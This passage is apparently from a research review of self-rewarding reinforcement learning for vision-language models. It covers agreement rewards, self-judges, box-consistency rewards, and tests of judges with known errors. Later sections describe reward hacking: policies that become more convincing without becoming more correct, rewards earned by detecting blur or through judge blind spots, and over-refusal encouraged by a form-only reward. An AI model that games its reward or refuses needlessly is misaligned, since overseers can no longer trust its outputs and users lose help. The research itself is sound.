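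He, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *VisPlay*, measured how much less reliable. Their questioner also earns most when the answers are split, and training keeps only questions where the top answer has between 25% and 75% of the votes. Over three rounds, the questions became harder and the estimated accuracy of the voted labels fell from 72% to 65% and then 61%. (Another language model made these estimates.)

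Qwen2.5-VL-3B's average score on seven benchmarks still rose from 30.6 to 47.3. That gain is hard to interpret, because the untrained model scored only 20% on MMMU, which He and colleagues describe as a four-choice test, and 33% on a yes/no test of hallucination. Both scores are below random guessing, so the untrained model probably often failed to give its answer in a usable format. Training may have improved the format of its answers more than its perception. He and colleagues report that the 7B model rose from 23.1% to 38.3% on MMMU with training, but Thawakar and colleagues measured 51.1% for the same untrained model on MMMU's validation questions.

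EvoLMM's own gains are smaller and more believable. With its gradual reward, Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 84.0% to 86.7% on ChartQA and from 68.5% to 70.5% on MathVista. With an all-or-nothing agreement reward, the model reached only 84.6% and 68.9%, and its scores fell on five of the eight benchmarks. MM-UPT did well with an all-or-nothing reward, but its main experiments used questions written by people, and it compared the responses within each group. The advantage of a gradual reward may therefore be specific to EvoLMM's training method.

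A model's sampled answers may also all agree even though it gives the individual words low confidence. *Ask, Solve, Generate* (Thawkar, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds this word-level uncertainty to the proposer's reward.

### Adding a judge to the vote

In March 2026, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Judge Themselves*, added a second opinion. The judge is a frozen copy of the policy from before training. It sees the image, the question and the response, and gives a score from 0 to 1 based on the answer (50%), the reasoning (30%) and the use of the image (20%). A function g turns this score into a multiplier:

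reward = share of responses with the same answer × g(judge's score)

With the published settings, g ranges only from 0.94 for the worst response to 1.03 for the best. The policy answers each question eight times, and even when the vote is as close as four to three, the more popular answer earns a higher reward regardless of the judge's assessment. The judge can therefore only separate responses whose answers are equally popular, which matters most when all eight agree and the vote provides no signal.

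The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B after training on Geometry3K. The average covers five reasoning benchmarks, including MathVision. MMVP tests visual details that VLMs often get wrong.

| Training | MathVision | Average of five | ChartQA | MMVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 34.6 | 85.7 | 77.2 |
| Majority vote (MM-UPT) | 27.5 | 35.4 | 84.8 | 76.4 |
| Vote share and judge | 30.9 | 37.9 | 85.4 | 77.6 |
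| GRPO with labelled answers | 29.1 | 37.7 | not reported | not reported |

The method matched labelled training on the reasoning benchmarks, but scores on the two tests closest to perception hardly changed. Those scores rose more after training on MMR1, to 87.2 and 79.8. Majority voting lowered ChartQA scores with all three training sets. Gains on mathematics are weak evidence of better perception, since Ye and colleagues got much of the usual gain by training on gray canvases.

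The MathVision test has 304 problems, so the gain of 5.9 points means 18 more correct answers. The method raised the MathVision score of the stronger Qwen3-VL-8B only from 53.0 to 53.5, while majority voting lowered it to 51.7.

Adding the judge raised the MathVision score from 25.2, with vote share as the only reward, to 30.1, a surprisingly large gain for such a small multiplier. This was before a further change to how the method compares rewards within a group. One possible reason for the gain is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges the small reward differences from the judge when all the answers agree.

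A frozen copy of the policy is also likely to make the same mistakes as the policy. Wu and colleagues checked how often the judge's top answer was also the most common one on a batch of Geometry3K questions. Agreement rose from 41.2% before training to 73.8% after it. They interpret this as a shift towards better reasoning, and the accuracy of the most common answer did rise, from 36.3% to 48.6%. But after training, the two must still agree on a wrong answer for at least 25.2% of questions, because they agree more often than the most common answer is right.

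In the paper's example of such an error, a quadrilateral's corners divide the sides of a 9-foot square in the ratio 1:2, so the quadrilateral's area is 45 square feet. The policy settled on 36, and the judge approved that answer. On such questions, the reward increases the policy's confidence in the wrong answer.

### Boxes that move with the image

Venkatraman, Thawkar and colleagues (2026) published VISE in June 2026, in *Paying More Attention to Visual Tokens in Self-Evolving Large Multimodal Models*. The team includes several of the researchers behind EvoLMM, and they argue that agreement rewards let a model rely on its language habits instead of the image. VISE needs only unlabelled photographs. Each training step works as follows:

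1. The policy names a prominent object, such as "the brown dog", and draws a box around it.
2. A program flips the image, crops it, or slightly rotates, scales and shifts it. The program applies the same change to the box to work out where the new box should be.
3. The policy draws a box around the same object in the altered image. The geometric reward measures how closely this box matches the expected one.
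4. The program returns to the original image and blurs the area inside the first box. The policy judges whether the object is clearly visible, once with the original image and once with the blurred version. The semantic reward is 1 if the answers are yes and then no, and 0 otherwise.
5. The total reward is the average of the two. If it exceeds a moving average of recent rewards, the update makes the first box more likely.

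The geometric reward uses generalized IoU (GIoU), the variant of IoU that tells near misses from distant ones:

GIoU = IoU − (area of C − area of union) / area of C

geometric reward = (GIoU + 1) / 2

C is the smallest upright rectangle that contains both boxes. Suppose the image is 1,000 units wide and the first box runs from (100, 200) to (300, 500). After a horizontal flip, the expected box runs from (700, 200) to (900, 500). The policy draws a box from (720, 200) to (920, 500). The overlap is 54,000 and the union is 66,000, so the IoU is 0.82. C has the same area as the union, so the GIoU is also 0.82 and the reward is 0.91.

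If the policy instead repeated its original box, the IoU would be 0. The union would be 120,000 and C would be 240,000, so GIoU would be −0.5 and the reward 0.25. A policy that ignores the image can't reliably place the second box, so this is a better test of whether the policy uses the image than checking whether its answers to an unchanged image agree.

The reward can also penalise a correct reading. If the policy names "the dog on the left" and the program flips the image, that description now fits a different dog. The prompt for naming objects discourages ambiguity but gives "the red car in the center" as an example, so it allows descriptions by position. These mistaken penalties may be why flips were the least useful alteration when the team tested each kind separately.

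A box can also be consistent without being accurate. A box around the whole image stays the same after a flip and earns the full geometric reward. Venkatraman and colleagues introduce the semantic reward partly to address the problem of large, stable boxes. But blurring the whole image hides every object, so the oversized box can earn that reward too. The policy starts by drawing reasonable boxes, and a penalty keeps it close to its starting point, so training may never produce boxes this large. None of the paper's 18 benchmarks measures box accuracy, so the results don't show whether the boxes grew.

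Neither reward checks whether the policy names the object correctly. A policy that calls a fox "the brown dog" throughout, draws matching boxes, and no longer detects the "dog" after the blur still receives both rewards in full.

### Could the policy simply detect the blur?

The semantic reward is meant to test whether the policy's judgement depends on the right part of the image. If the box covers a patch of lawn instead of the dog, the dog is still visible after the blur, so an accurate judge answers yes and the reward is 0. But a judge that answers no whenever part of the image is blurred would give the misplaced box a reward of 1.

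The prompt makes this shortcut easier by telling the policy to answer no if the object is "too blurred/obscured". The update applies only to the text of the first box, so training doesn't directly reward the visibility answers. The main risk is therefore that the policy already reacts to blur before training and rewards badly placed boxes from the start.

The team compared several ways of hiding the region. The 2B model scored 21.5 on COCO captions before training. After training, it scored 38.4 with the standard blur, 33.4 with the region blacked out, and 30.4 with added noise. The gains therefore don't depend on blur alone, but a policy could notice a black or noisy patch just as easily as a blurred one. The paper doesn't report a direct test of this, which would blur a patch of the same size away from the object and count how often the policy still reports the object.

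### Better captions or a different style?

Venkatraman and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL models of four sizes on 4,000 COCO photographs that were not used for testing. The table shows CIDEr, which measures how closely the wording matches human captions, along with CHAIR-I and object recall.

| Model size | CIDEr, before | CIDEr, after | CHAIR-I, before | CHAIR-I, after | Recall, before | Recall, after |
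|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 21.54 | 38.39 | 13.2% | 8.2% | 72.1% | 72.3% |
| 4B | 27.35 | 39.65 | 12.9% | 11.9% | 74.9% | 75.7% |
| 8B | 29.01 | 38.49 | 11.2% | 10.8% | 75.4% | 75.8% |
| 32B | 33.45 | 42.17 | 10.9% | 10.4% | 76.5% | 77.5% |

The CIDEr gains are striking for a method that never rewards a caption, but much of the increase probably reflects style. COCO's human captions are about ten words long, so a detailed description scores poorly against them even if it is accurate. This explains how Qwen3-VL-2B can start at 21.5 when TopDown, a captioning model in the 2018 study by Rohrbach and colleagues, scored over 100. VISE trains the policy on very short outputs, which might also make its captions shorter or plainer, but the paper doesn't report caption lengths.

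Two results support this explanation. METEOR, which also measures overlap with human captions but penalises extra words less than CIDEr does, rose only from 26.3 to 27.4 for the 2B model. CIDEr rose by about nine points for the 8B and 32B models, although their hallucination rates hardly changed.

The 2B model's drop in CHAIR-I is better evidence of improved perception. Recall stayed level, so its captions mentioned as many real objects and fewer invented ones. CHAIR-S fell less sharply, from 46.0% to 40.5%, and accuracy on POPE rose by one point. The model also gained 2.1 points on CaptionQA, which tests how useful captions are for answering questions. Together these results suggest a real but moderate improvement in a small model.

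The evidence is much weaker for larger models. CHAIR-I fell by only about 0.4 points at 8B and 32B. The 8B model's POPE accuracy rose from 89.9% to 90.3%, but the standard deviation over three training runs was about half a point, so the difference could be due to chance. Venkatraman and colleagues suggest that larger models already use the image well and have less room to improve. VISE also lowered CHAIR-I by only about 0.3 points in three 8B to 12B models from other families.

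Most of the gain comes from the semantic reward:

| Reward | 2B, CIDEr | 2B, CHAIR-I | 8B, CIDEr | 8B, CHAIR-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 21.54 | 13.2% | 29.01 | 11.2% |
| Random numbers | 21.38 | not reported | 29.12 | not reported |
| Geometric only | 26.37 | 11.9% | 31.84 | 11.0% |
| Semantic only | 35.53 | 9.1% | 35.27 | 10.9% |
| Both | 38.39 | 8.2% | 38.49 | 10.8% |

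The random reward shows that the photographs and the training procedure don't improve captions by themselves, but it doesn't rule out a change of style. Random rewards push the policy in no consistent direction, so their effects mostly cancel out, while any systematic reward for writing boxes might affect how the model writes captions. Comparing captions of equal length would help separate the two effects.

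The team also argues that agreement rewards harm captions. At 2B, a model trained with EvoLMM scored 20.8 on COCO CIDEr, slightly below the untrained model's 21.5. A drop this small means little if CIDEr mostly measures style. At the three larger sizes, the EvoLMM model scored higher than the untrained one.

Other results at 2B support the concern better. EvoLMM raised accuracy on ScienceQA from 79.4% to 83.0%, but lowered it from 40.8% to 38.0% on OK-VQA, a set of questions about photographs, and from 89.0% to 87.6% on POPE. The training images could explain part of this, since EvoLMM learned from charts and diagrams, while VISE learned from photographs. Training both on the same photographs would be a fairer comparison.

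### Rewarding dependence on the image through the objective

*Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces PAPO, which keeps the ordinary reward for labelled answers but adds a term to the training objective. A program masks about 60% of the image, and the term measures how much the probabilities of the response's words change. Training increases this difference, so the policy learns to write responses that would be less likely without the full image. The term has no upper limit, and the policy can inflate it until its output collapses, so PAPO also penalizes randomness in the output. With GRPO, PAPO raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average from 58.8 to 61.7. The paper's largest relative gain in the overall average, 17.5%, comes from a comparison with a DAPO run that collapsed late in training. In a manual check, perception errors fell by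 30.5%. However, the added term rewards dependence on the image even when the model misreads it, because the model has to see a bar in a chart to misread its height. *CPPO* (2026) applies the idea only to words that depend on the image, and also trains the policy to keep its predictions stable when the image is altered but keeps the relevant information.

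## Tests of models as judges of their own perception

Several of the methods described so far use a VLM's judgement as a reward, and most of the evidence for them is the scores of the trained policies. Other researchers have tested the judges directly by giving them responses with known errors and counting how many they catch. Many of the results look much worse than those from the yes/no checks on captions, in which models denied far more of the objects they had invented than of the real ones.

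### Finding one false claim

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) tested nine judges in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*. They took correct worked answers to questions about images and changed one visual claim in each to a false one. For the sales chart, one version would put the 2020 bar at 60 and the other at 50. Each judge saw the image and scored both versions. A judge's detection rate is the share of pairs in which it gave the correct version the higher score.

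They then edited the image so that the false claim became true, and measured whether the judge's verdict on that claim changed:

grounding score = share of verdicts that change after this edit − share that change after an irrelevant edit

| Judge | Detection rate | Grounding score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.48 | −0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.64 | 0.21 |
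| GPT-4o | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.87 | 0.70 |

VisualPRM, a small model trained specifically to judge reasoning steps, nearly matched the much newer Gemini 3.5 Flash. Training a judge for the task can evidently make up for much of a gap in general ability. The rates are rough because each is an average over four test sets, two of which have only 16 and 22 items. Ties count as misses, so a judge that guesses can score below 0.50. For example, one that gives equal scores to 40% of the pairs and guesses on the rest would score only 0.30.

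Khanbayov and Kurban prove that a judge can get a low grounding score not only by ignoring the image but also by reading the original image correctly and misreading the edited one. On the 22 ScienceQA items, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision had a grounding score of zero even though it caught every false claim in the original images, which it couldn't have done if it had ignored them. Under the paper's assumptions, the detection rate equals the judge's accuracy at reading the original images, so it predicts performance on unedited images better than the grounding score does.

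In larger benchmarks, the model picks the better of two responses, so guessing scores about 50%. On the hallucination items of VL-RewardBench, *Learning What Matters* (2026) lists 34.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 67.6% for GPT-4o and 79.8% for Skywork-VL-Reward, a 7B model trained to score responses. GPT-4o-mini did worse than guessing, so it must have systematically preferred the wrong response, probably because invented details make a response look more informative. Khanbayov and Kurban cite earlier work in which VLM judges favoured the more informative answer even when it contradicted the image. In that work, showing the image raised accuracy on VL-RewardBench by less than 5%.

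Multimodal RewardBench 2 is newer and harder. *MJ1* (2026) reports scores of 70% to 76% for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 and about 64% for the best open models. Khanbayov and Kurban cite 75% to 80% for the strongest model and over 90% for people. The benchmark covers edited images as well as reasoning about images, so these scores don't measure perception alone. They also predate current models, which probably judge better.

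### Choosing among whole answers

In *Aha Moment Revisited* (2025), Wu, Li and colleagues gave VLMs a harder task. Each model answered a question four times, then received all four answers and chose the best, once with the image and once without. The table shows accuracy on 754 geometry questions from GeoQA, with a majority vote for comparison. All the models except Qwen2-VL-2B had been trained with reinforcement learning.

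| Model | Single answer | Own choice, with image | Own choice, without image | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 13.8 | 16.3 | 15.6 | 16.0 |
| R1-VL-2B | 26.9 | 28.9 | 28.2 | 30.2 |
| R1-VL-7B | 39.7 | 44.6 | 43.9 | 44.2 |
| VLAA-Thinker-3B | 44.2 | 27.5 | 31.6 | 46.4 |
| VLAA-Thinker-7B | 48.3 | 44.3 | 46.2 | 52.1 |
| VL-Rethinker-7B | 60.1 | 59.9 | 59.8 | 61.9 |

Four of the six models did slightly better with the image, by 0.1 to 0.7 points, and only the two VLAA-Thinker models did worse. The claim in the paper's introduction that the judge performs better without the image is therefore too strong. On MathVista, leaving out the image helped three of the five trained models when they chose among four answers, and two of the five when they chose among eight.

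Across both datasets and both numbers of answers, the trained models did better with the image in nine comparisons and better without it in ten, with one tie. Their average accuracy was 50.1% with the image and 50.2% without. Gaining nothing from the image on average is a poor result for a judge of visual questions, but the responses themselves may be part of the reason. The image can only help a judge choose between responses that read the diagram differently. If all four responses read it the same way, they differ only in their reasoning, and the text contains everything the judge can use.

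VLAA-Thinker-3B's score of 27.5% probably has little to do with vision. Picking one of the four answers at random should score about 44.2%, the accuracy of a single answer. The model scored so far below this that the procedure itself must have failed. Wu and colleagues report that the VLAA-Thinker models tended to answer the question again instead of choosing a response.

The evidence for majority voting is much stronger. In 19 of the 20 comparisons, voting did better than letting the models choose an answer with the image provided. For small models like these, agreement between answers was a better signal than the model's own judgments.

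### "Let me check the figure again"

VLMs that reason at length often write that they will look at the image again. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, tested whether they do. For 800 images from four benchmarks, annotators used an image-editing model to make a similar image with a different right answer to the same question. The test, VisualSwap, then has three steps:

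1. The model sees one image of the pair and writes its reasoning and answer.
2. A program replaces the image with the other one and adds a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to the end of the model's text.
3. The model continues from there. Its final answer counts as right only if it fits the new image.

In the sales chart, the 2020 bar might grow from 60 to 70 while the model's text still gives 60. The table compares instruct models, which developers train to answer fairly directly, with thinking models, which they train to reason at length before answering.

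| Model | Instruct, no swap | Instruct, after swap | Thinking, no swap | Thinking, after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.1 | 46.6 | 76.0 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.6 | 61.8 | 84.9 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 81.1 | 61.3 | 88.8 | 34.1 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 48.4 | 21.4 | 69.8 | 27.4 |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B-A3B | 63.3 | 29.0 | 79.9 | 19.6 |

Every thinking model lost more than its instruct counterpart. The abstract's figure of nearly three times as vulnerable is the top of the range. Qwen3-VL-32B lost 48.3 points in the thinking version and 17.9 in the instruct version, a ratio of 2.7. For OpenVLThinker-7B and the instruct model it builds on, the ratio was 1.1. Larger models weren't more resistant.

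The models could read the new images. When Shi and colleagues showed each image of a pair on its own, a model's accuracy on the two differed by at most 6.3 points. This largely rules out the explanation that Khanbayov and Kurban raise for low grounding scores. Accuracy also recovered when the request to look again came in a new user message instead of in the model's own text. The largest thinking model then scored 85.4%, close to its 88.8% without a swap, and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking rose from 36.6% to 67.5%.

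Accuracy also fell steadily as the test kept more of the model's earlier reasoning. Shi and colleagues then doubled the weight that Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking gave to the image when generating each new token. Its accuracy after a swap rose from 36.6% to 54.8% without any training, so too little attention to the image causes at least part of the failure.

Images don't normally change in the middle of an answer, but a misreading creates a similar conflict between the image and the text already written, and in this test the models usually followed the text. The inserted sentence didn't cause this, because accuracy was similar or lower when the image was swapped where the models had written such a sentence themselves. A reward for sentences about rechecking would therefore mostly teach a policy to write them. Running a self-check as a separate request, as OSCAR and RLAIF-V do, seems much safer.

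The test uses only open models, 15 in all, because the method requires continuing a model's own text with a different image, which closed models don't allow.

### Outside judges and self-checks

*When to Rethink* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined how much the judge's ability matters. Qwen2.5-VL answered questions about images, and a judge saw the image, question and answer and replied yes or no. If the judge replied no, Qwen2.5-VL answered again. The outside judges were InternVL3 models with 2, 8, 14 and 38 billion parameters. Checking improved accuracy on all three benchmarks, and larger judges generally helped more.

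When models checked their own answers, their average scores over five benchmarks also rose, from 55.1% to 57.5% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and from 60.5% to 63.6% for the 7B model. On VQA, a set of questions about everyday images, the 3B model's final accuracy ranged from 47.2% to 52.4%, depending on which of five wordings of the checking prompt was used.

Adding steps to the check made it less reliable. In one variant, the model wrote and answered its own checking questions before giving a verdict. On questions about tables, accuracy was 52.8% with no checking, 53.7% with one checking question, and 51.4% with three.

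Zhu and colleagues also measured how often the self-check correctly accepted a right answer or sent back a wrong one. The averages for three models ranged from 69% to 72%. These figures are less impressive when compared with a fixed rule. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answers about 80% of ScienceQA questions correctly, so accepting every answer would be right equally often, and the self-check was right 83% of the time. On VQA, the model answers only 43% of questions correctly, so rejecting every answer would be right 57% of the time, and the self-check reached 64%.

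Training the self-check on labelled answers raised these averages to between 77% and 80%. The trained models also gave better answers, but the paper doesn't establish how much of that improvement comes from the self-check. The scores it reports for ordinary GRPO training are identical to the untrained models' scores, to the second decimal place, on every benchmark, so they can't be used for a comparison with answer-only training.

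The experiments provide good evidence that better judges help. They don't compare a self-judge with an unrelated judge of equal ability, so they can't show whether a judge's independence from the policy also helps.

### Why single questions are easier

These results are compatible with the good yes/no checks on captions, because the tasks differ in at least three ways.

A single question covers one claim, while a verdict on a whole response combines many. Suppose a judge rejects 62% of false claims and 9% of true ones, roughly LLaVA-1.5-7B's rates for objects if the false alarms are at the top of the range that Wang and Lai found. Suppose also that it rejects a response if any claim fails, and that its errors are independent:

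| What the judge assesses | Chance of rejection |
|---|---|
| One true claim | 9% |
| One false claim | 62% |
| A response with ten true claims | 1 − 0.91¹⁰ = 61% |
| A response with nine true claims and one false | 1 − 0.91⁹ × 0.38 = 84% |

The judge rejects false single claims about seven times as often as true ones. For whole responses, the ratio falls to 1.4, although the judge's perception is the same. Real judges don't necessarily follow this rule, but the example shows how small error rates add up. The example also fits the results of *RLAIF-V*, where claim-by-claim labels worked and overall scores barely helped. Splitting the response helps only if the questions cover the claims it makes, which may be why the checking questions that Zhu and colleagues' model wrote for itself did so badly.

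The judge's input also differs. In the caption checks, the model gets the image and a fresh question. In VisualSwap, it gets the new image and its own long argument, which contradicts the image, and it continues that argument. Wang and Lai's tests suggest that showing a model its earlier text does limited harm by itself. Continuing the same response seems to do much more harm than answering a new request, which fits the recovery that Shi and colleagues saw after a user's message.

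The caption checks cover common objects in photographs, such as clocks and chairs. Many of the other tests involve chart values, angles or geometric details, which the judge reads less reliably. Good results on COCO objects are therefore weak evidence that a model can check its own reading of a diagram.

### Training against a judge that lacks the answer

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied the effects of training a model on its own verdicts about its answers. The experiments used only text, mainly grade-school mathematics problems. Qwen3-4B wrote several answers to each problem and judged them without a reference answer. Zhou then trained the model with DPO to prefer the answers it had accepted. A separate program compared the answers with the real solutions, but Zhou did not use its results in training.

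After two rounds, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, while only about 20% were right both before and after. The difference between acceptance and accuracy follows from the judge's two kinds of error:

acceptance − accuracy = (share wrong × share of wrong answers accepted) − (share right × share of right answers rejected)

In one run, 80% of the policy's answers were wrong, and by the end the judge accepted 91% of the wrong answers and rejected about 4% of the right ones. The judge's acceptance rate therefore exceeded the policy's accuracy by 0.80 × 0.91 − 0.20 × 0.04, or about 72 percentage points. This gap can never exceed the share of wrong answers, so a policy that is usually right has little room to exploit its judge. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the policy answer almost without reasoning. When the policy reasoned normally and got 84% right, the gap was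 only 9 points.

After training, other judges also accepted more of the wrong answers. The rate rose from 48% to 57% with a Llama judge and from 76% to 92% with a Gemma judge. Even requiring Qwen, Llama and Gemma all to accept an answer let through 55% of the wrong ones in the most favourable of three runs. An external judge therefore isn't safe merely because it comes from another model family.

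When the prompt told the judge to recompute the answer, it still accepted 72% of wrong answers. It accepted only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer first, with the policy's answer still visible. In a related version, the judge solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer, and the program accepted the policy's answer only if the two matched. When this version was used as the reward, false acceptances stayed at zero in the test sample, but the policy didn't become more accurate.

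A visual judge could likewise write down the height of the 2020 bar before reading the response. This would probably help against persuasive wording, but less than it did in mathematics. Zhou's model solved 93% of the problems as a judge, but only 20% as a policy with its reasoning suppressed. A visual judge could not gain such an advantage as easily, since more reasoning hardly improved the vision scores in *Humanity's First Exam*. If the policy and the judge both read the bar as 50, writing down the height first changes nothing. Zhou notes that the method assumes that the judge can solve the task and that its errors are largely independent of the policy's. In a test on programming problems, the method made the smallest judge worse, because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong.

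### When the image makes the judge more lenient

In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a small disadvantage to showing the image to a judge of perception. Their reward checks text answers to questions about images against a list of criteria with written reference values. Where possible, a language model extracts a value from the response and a rule compares it with the reference. Otherwise, the language model judges whether the response meets the criterion. The model does not see the image in either case.

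To audit this reward, they had a language model write 1,000 bad responses, 250 of each of four kinds. They then compared the usual set-up, in which the judge doesn't receive the image, with one in which it does.

| Kind of bad response | Wrongly credited, without image | Wrongly credited, with image |
|---|---|---|
| No final answer | 11.5% | 14.1% |
| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 6.6% |
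| Written to fool the judge | 18.0% | 18.7% |

All four rates rose, while accuracy on ordinary responses stayed at about 95%. Yu and colleagues suggest that a judge with the image may work out the right answer and credit the response with it. There were so few responses of each kind that the individual differences could be due to chance. But they are consistent with a result from Xiao and colleagues' *Perception-R1*, where a judge with a list of facts and no image provided a better reward than one that saw the image and gave an overall rating.

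In both cases, the judge without the image could compare the response with written facts already extracted from the image, usually by a stronger model. Without such references, a judge that couldn't see the image could assess only whether the response was plausible, as in Zhou's experiments.

Rewards also have to be consistent. *VBVR-Pro* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models as judges of generated videos, a different task that also depends on exact colours, counts and positions. Its rule-based scorer agreed with individual human votes more than 60% of the time. GPT-5.5 did so 54% of the time, and people agreed with one another 77% of the time. When six other model judges scored the same videos again, their scores changed in 55% to 93% of cases, even with random sampling turned off.

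Most of these changes may be small, but GRPO can amplify them. If five equally good rollouts receive 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.82, the last one gets an advantage of +2.0, the same as if it were the only right answer in the group. Averaging several verdicts or rounding the scores would reduce the problem.

### A judge that changes with the policy

When a policy judges itself, each update can also change the judge. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (Chen and Pan, 2026) separated this effect from ordinary exploitation of a fixed judge. The paper studied image generation with Scale-RAE, a model that can both produce images and assess whether an image matches a prompt. The reward was how strongly the model answered "yes" when asked whether the image matched.

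They trained the generator in the same way in two conditions. In one, the judge used the weights being trained. In the other, it used a frozen copy of the original weights. The reward rose in both conditions while the images got worse:

| Judge | Change on GenEval | Change on DPG-Bench | Ranking of a fixed test set, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy | −7.6 | −3.0 | 0.812, 0.812 |
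| Shared weights | −9.4 | −3.9 | 0.812, 0.630 |

GenEval and DPG-Bench measure how well generated images follow their prompts. The last column shows the chance that the judge scores a good image above a bad one for the same prompt, where guessing gives 0.5. Because the test images never change, the drop to 0.630 means training made the judge itself less accurate.

Yet most of the loss also occurred when the judge was frozen. The generator produced images that the frozen judge overrated but that still looked normal. In one, a cat that should have faced the window faced the viewer. As the generator moved away from its starting point, the correlation between the frozen judge's scores and those of three outside models fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Each update of the judge on its own labels restored some of the agreement, but less than the update before.

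A small number of scores from outside models repaired much of this. Chen and Pan let the judge change for the first 250 steps and then froze it. With no outside scores, the GenEval score fell from 49.5 to 44.9. It rose to 54.4 when the outside models scored one image in sixteen, and to 60.2 with a more elaborate version of the method. When a separate VLM scored every image, the result was 56.0.

The numbers don't apply to VLMs that answer questions, because a generator can alter the picture, while such a VLM can alter only its text. These VLMs could still, in principle, fail in the same two ways. Vision-SR1 uses the weights being trained as the reader, and OSCAR's policy checks itself, so training could damage the reader or the self-check. Training can't damage the frozen judge in *When Models Judge Themselves*, but that judge can still have blind spots for the policy to exploit.

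Chen and Pan's test could easily be adapted to VLMs by having the judge score the same set of true and false claims about images at every checkpoint. A drop in accuracy would show damage to the judge, but steady accuracy would not rule out exploitation, because the policy could still be learning to make errors that the set doesn't contain.

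## A controlled study of reward hacking with images

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao et al., 2026) measured reward hacking directly by training the same models with different rewards and counting the bad responses each reward produced. The models were Qwen3-VL with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters.

In the main task, the model gets an image and a question, and should answer if the question is harmless and refuse if it is risky. The models first learned from 2,439 example responses written by the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. They then trained with GRPO on 649 questions, and the main test used another 320. The team also used a chart task for one important comparison.

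### Three rewards, each checking more

The simplest reward checks only the form of the response. A program uses the question's label, harmless or risky, and searches the response for refusal phrases such as "I cannot". For a harmless question, the reward is 1.5 for answering and -1.5 for refusing. For a risky question, it is 3 for refusing and -3 for answering. Each word subtracts 0.01, and a response of more than five words gets a bonus of 0.1.

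The second reward also checks the answer. It uses smaller scores for answering and refusing, halves them, and adds a term for overlap with a reference answer:

answer term = 3 · √(share of the reference's words that appear in the response)

Suppose someone asks how to prune the rose bush in a photograph. The overlap figures below are invented for illustration.

| Response | Overlap with reference | Form only | Form and answer |
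|---|---|---|---|
| A useful answer of 60 words | 49% | 1.00 | 2.10 |
| "Roses need some care, so handle them properly." | 4% | 1.52 | 1.12 |
| "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request." | 1% | −1.48 | −0.43 |

With the form-only reward, the empty answer beats the useful one because it is shorter. The answer term reverses the order.

The form-only reward also encourages too many refusals. The policy doesn't see the label, so it has to infer whether a question is risky. Refusing scores 6 points more than answering if the question is risky and 3 points less if it is harmless, so refusing has the higher expected reward whenever the probability of risk exceeds one third. The second reward raises this threshold only slightly, to 0.36 if the answer term is ignored. Most of its benefit on clearly labelled questions therefore probably comes from the overlap with the reference.

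The third reward adds visual evidence. In the keyword version, Qwen3.5-397B lists what is visible in each training image (19 entries on average), and a program compares the response's words with the list. In the other version, a VLM judges whether the response's main claims fit the image.

### The hacking rate and newly rewarded failures

Once training ended, Qwen3-VL-235B judged each response using the image, the label and a reference answer. The reward hacking rate is the share of responses it classed as hacking. Its instructions list as hacking generic or irrelevant answers, needless refusals, stock refusals, and responses too cautious to be useful. A specific, helpful answer that miscounts objects is not listed, so the rate measures perception only loosely on this task.

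The rate also doesn't show where the failures came from, because the model may have given equally bad responses before reinforcement learning. Yao and colleagues therefore compare each response with the one the model gave after supervised fine-tuning. The newly rewarded failure rate covers only the questions on which the training reward scores the later response higher:

newly rewarded failure rate = hacking responses whose reward rose / all responses whose reward rose

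Here is an invented count for 100 questions:

| | Questions | Hacking responses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward rose | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Reward stayed level or fell | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| All | 100 | 30 | 30% |

The hacking rate is 30% and the newly rewarded failure rate is 40%, so failures were more common where the reward rose. This suggests that failures tended to earn higher rewards, and GRPO makes higher-reward responses more likely. There would be no particular reason for the difference if the failures were only left over from the earlier model.

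Yao and colleagues found this pattern and concluded that reinforcement learning creates new failures. Their measure supports a slightly weaker claim, because it doesn't account for whether the earlier response was also bad. If a needless refusal shrinks from 20 words to 8, its reward rises by 0.12 and it counts as a newly rewarded failure, even though the model refused both times. A direct count of new failures would include only questions where the earlier response was acceptable and the later one wasn't.

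### Checking the answer helps at every size

The table shows the hacking rate on the 320 clearly labelled test questions.

| Model size | Form only | Form and answer | Form, answer and keyword evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked less, but the reward also mattered. The 4B model trained with the answer check had a lower hacking rate than the 32B model trained on form alone.

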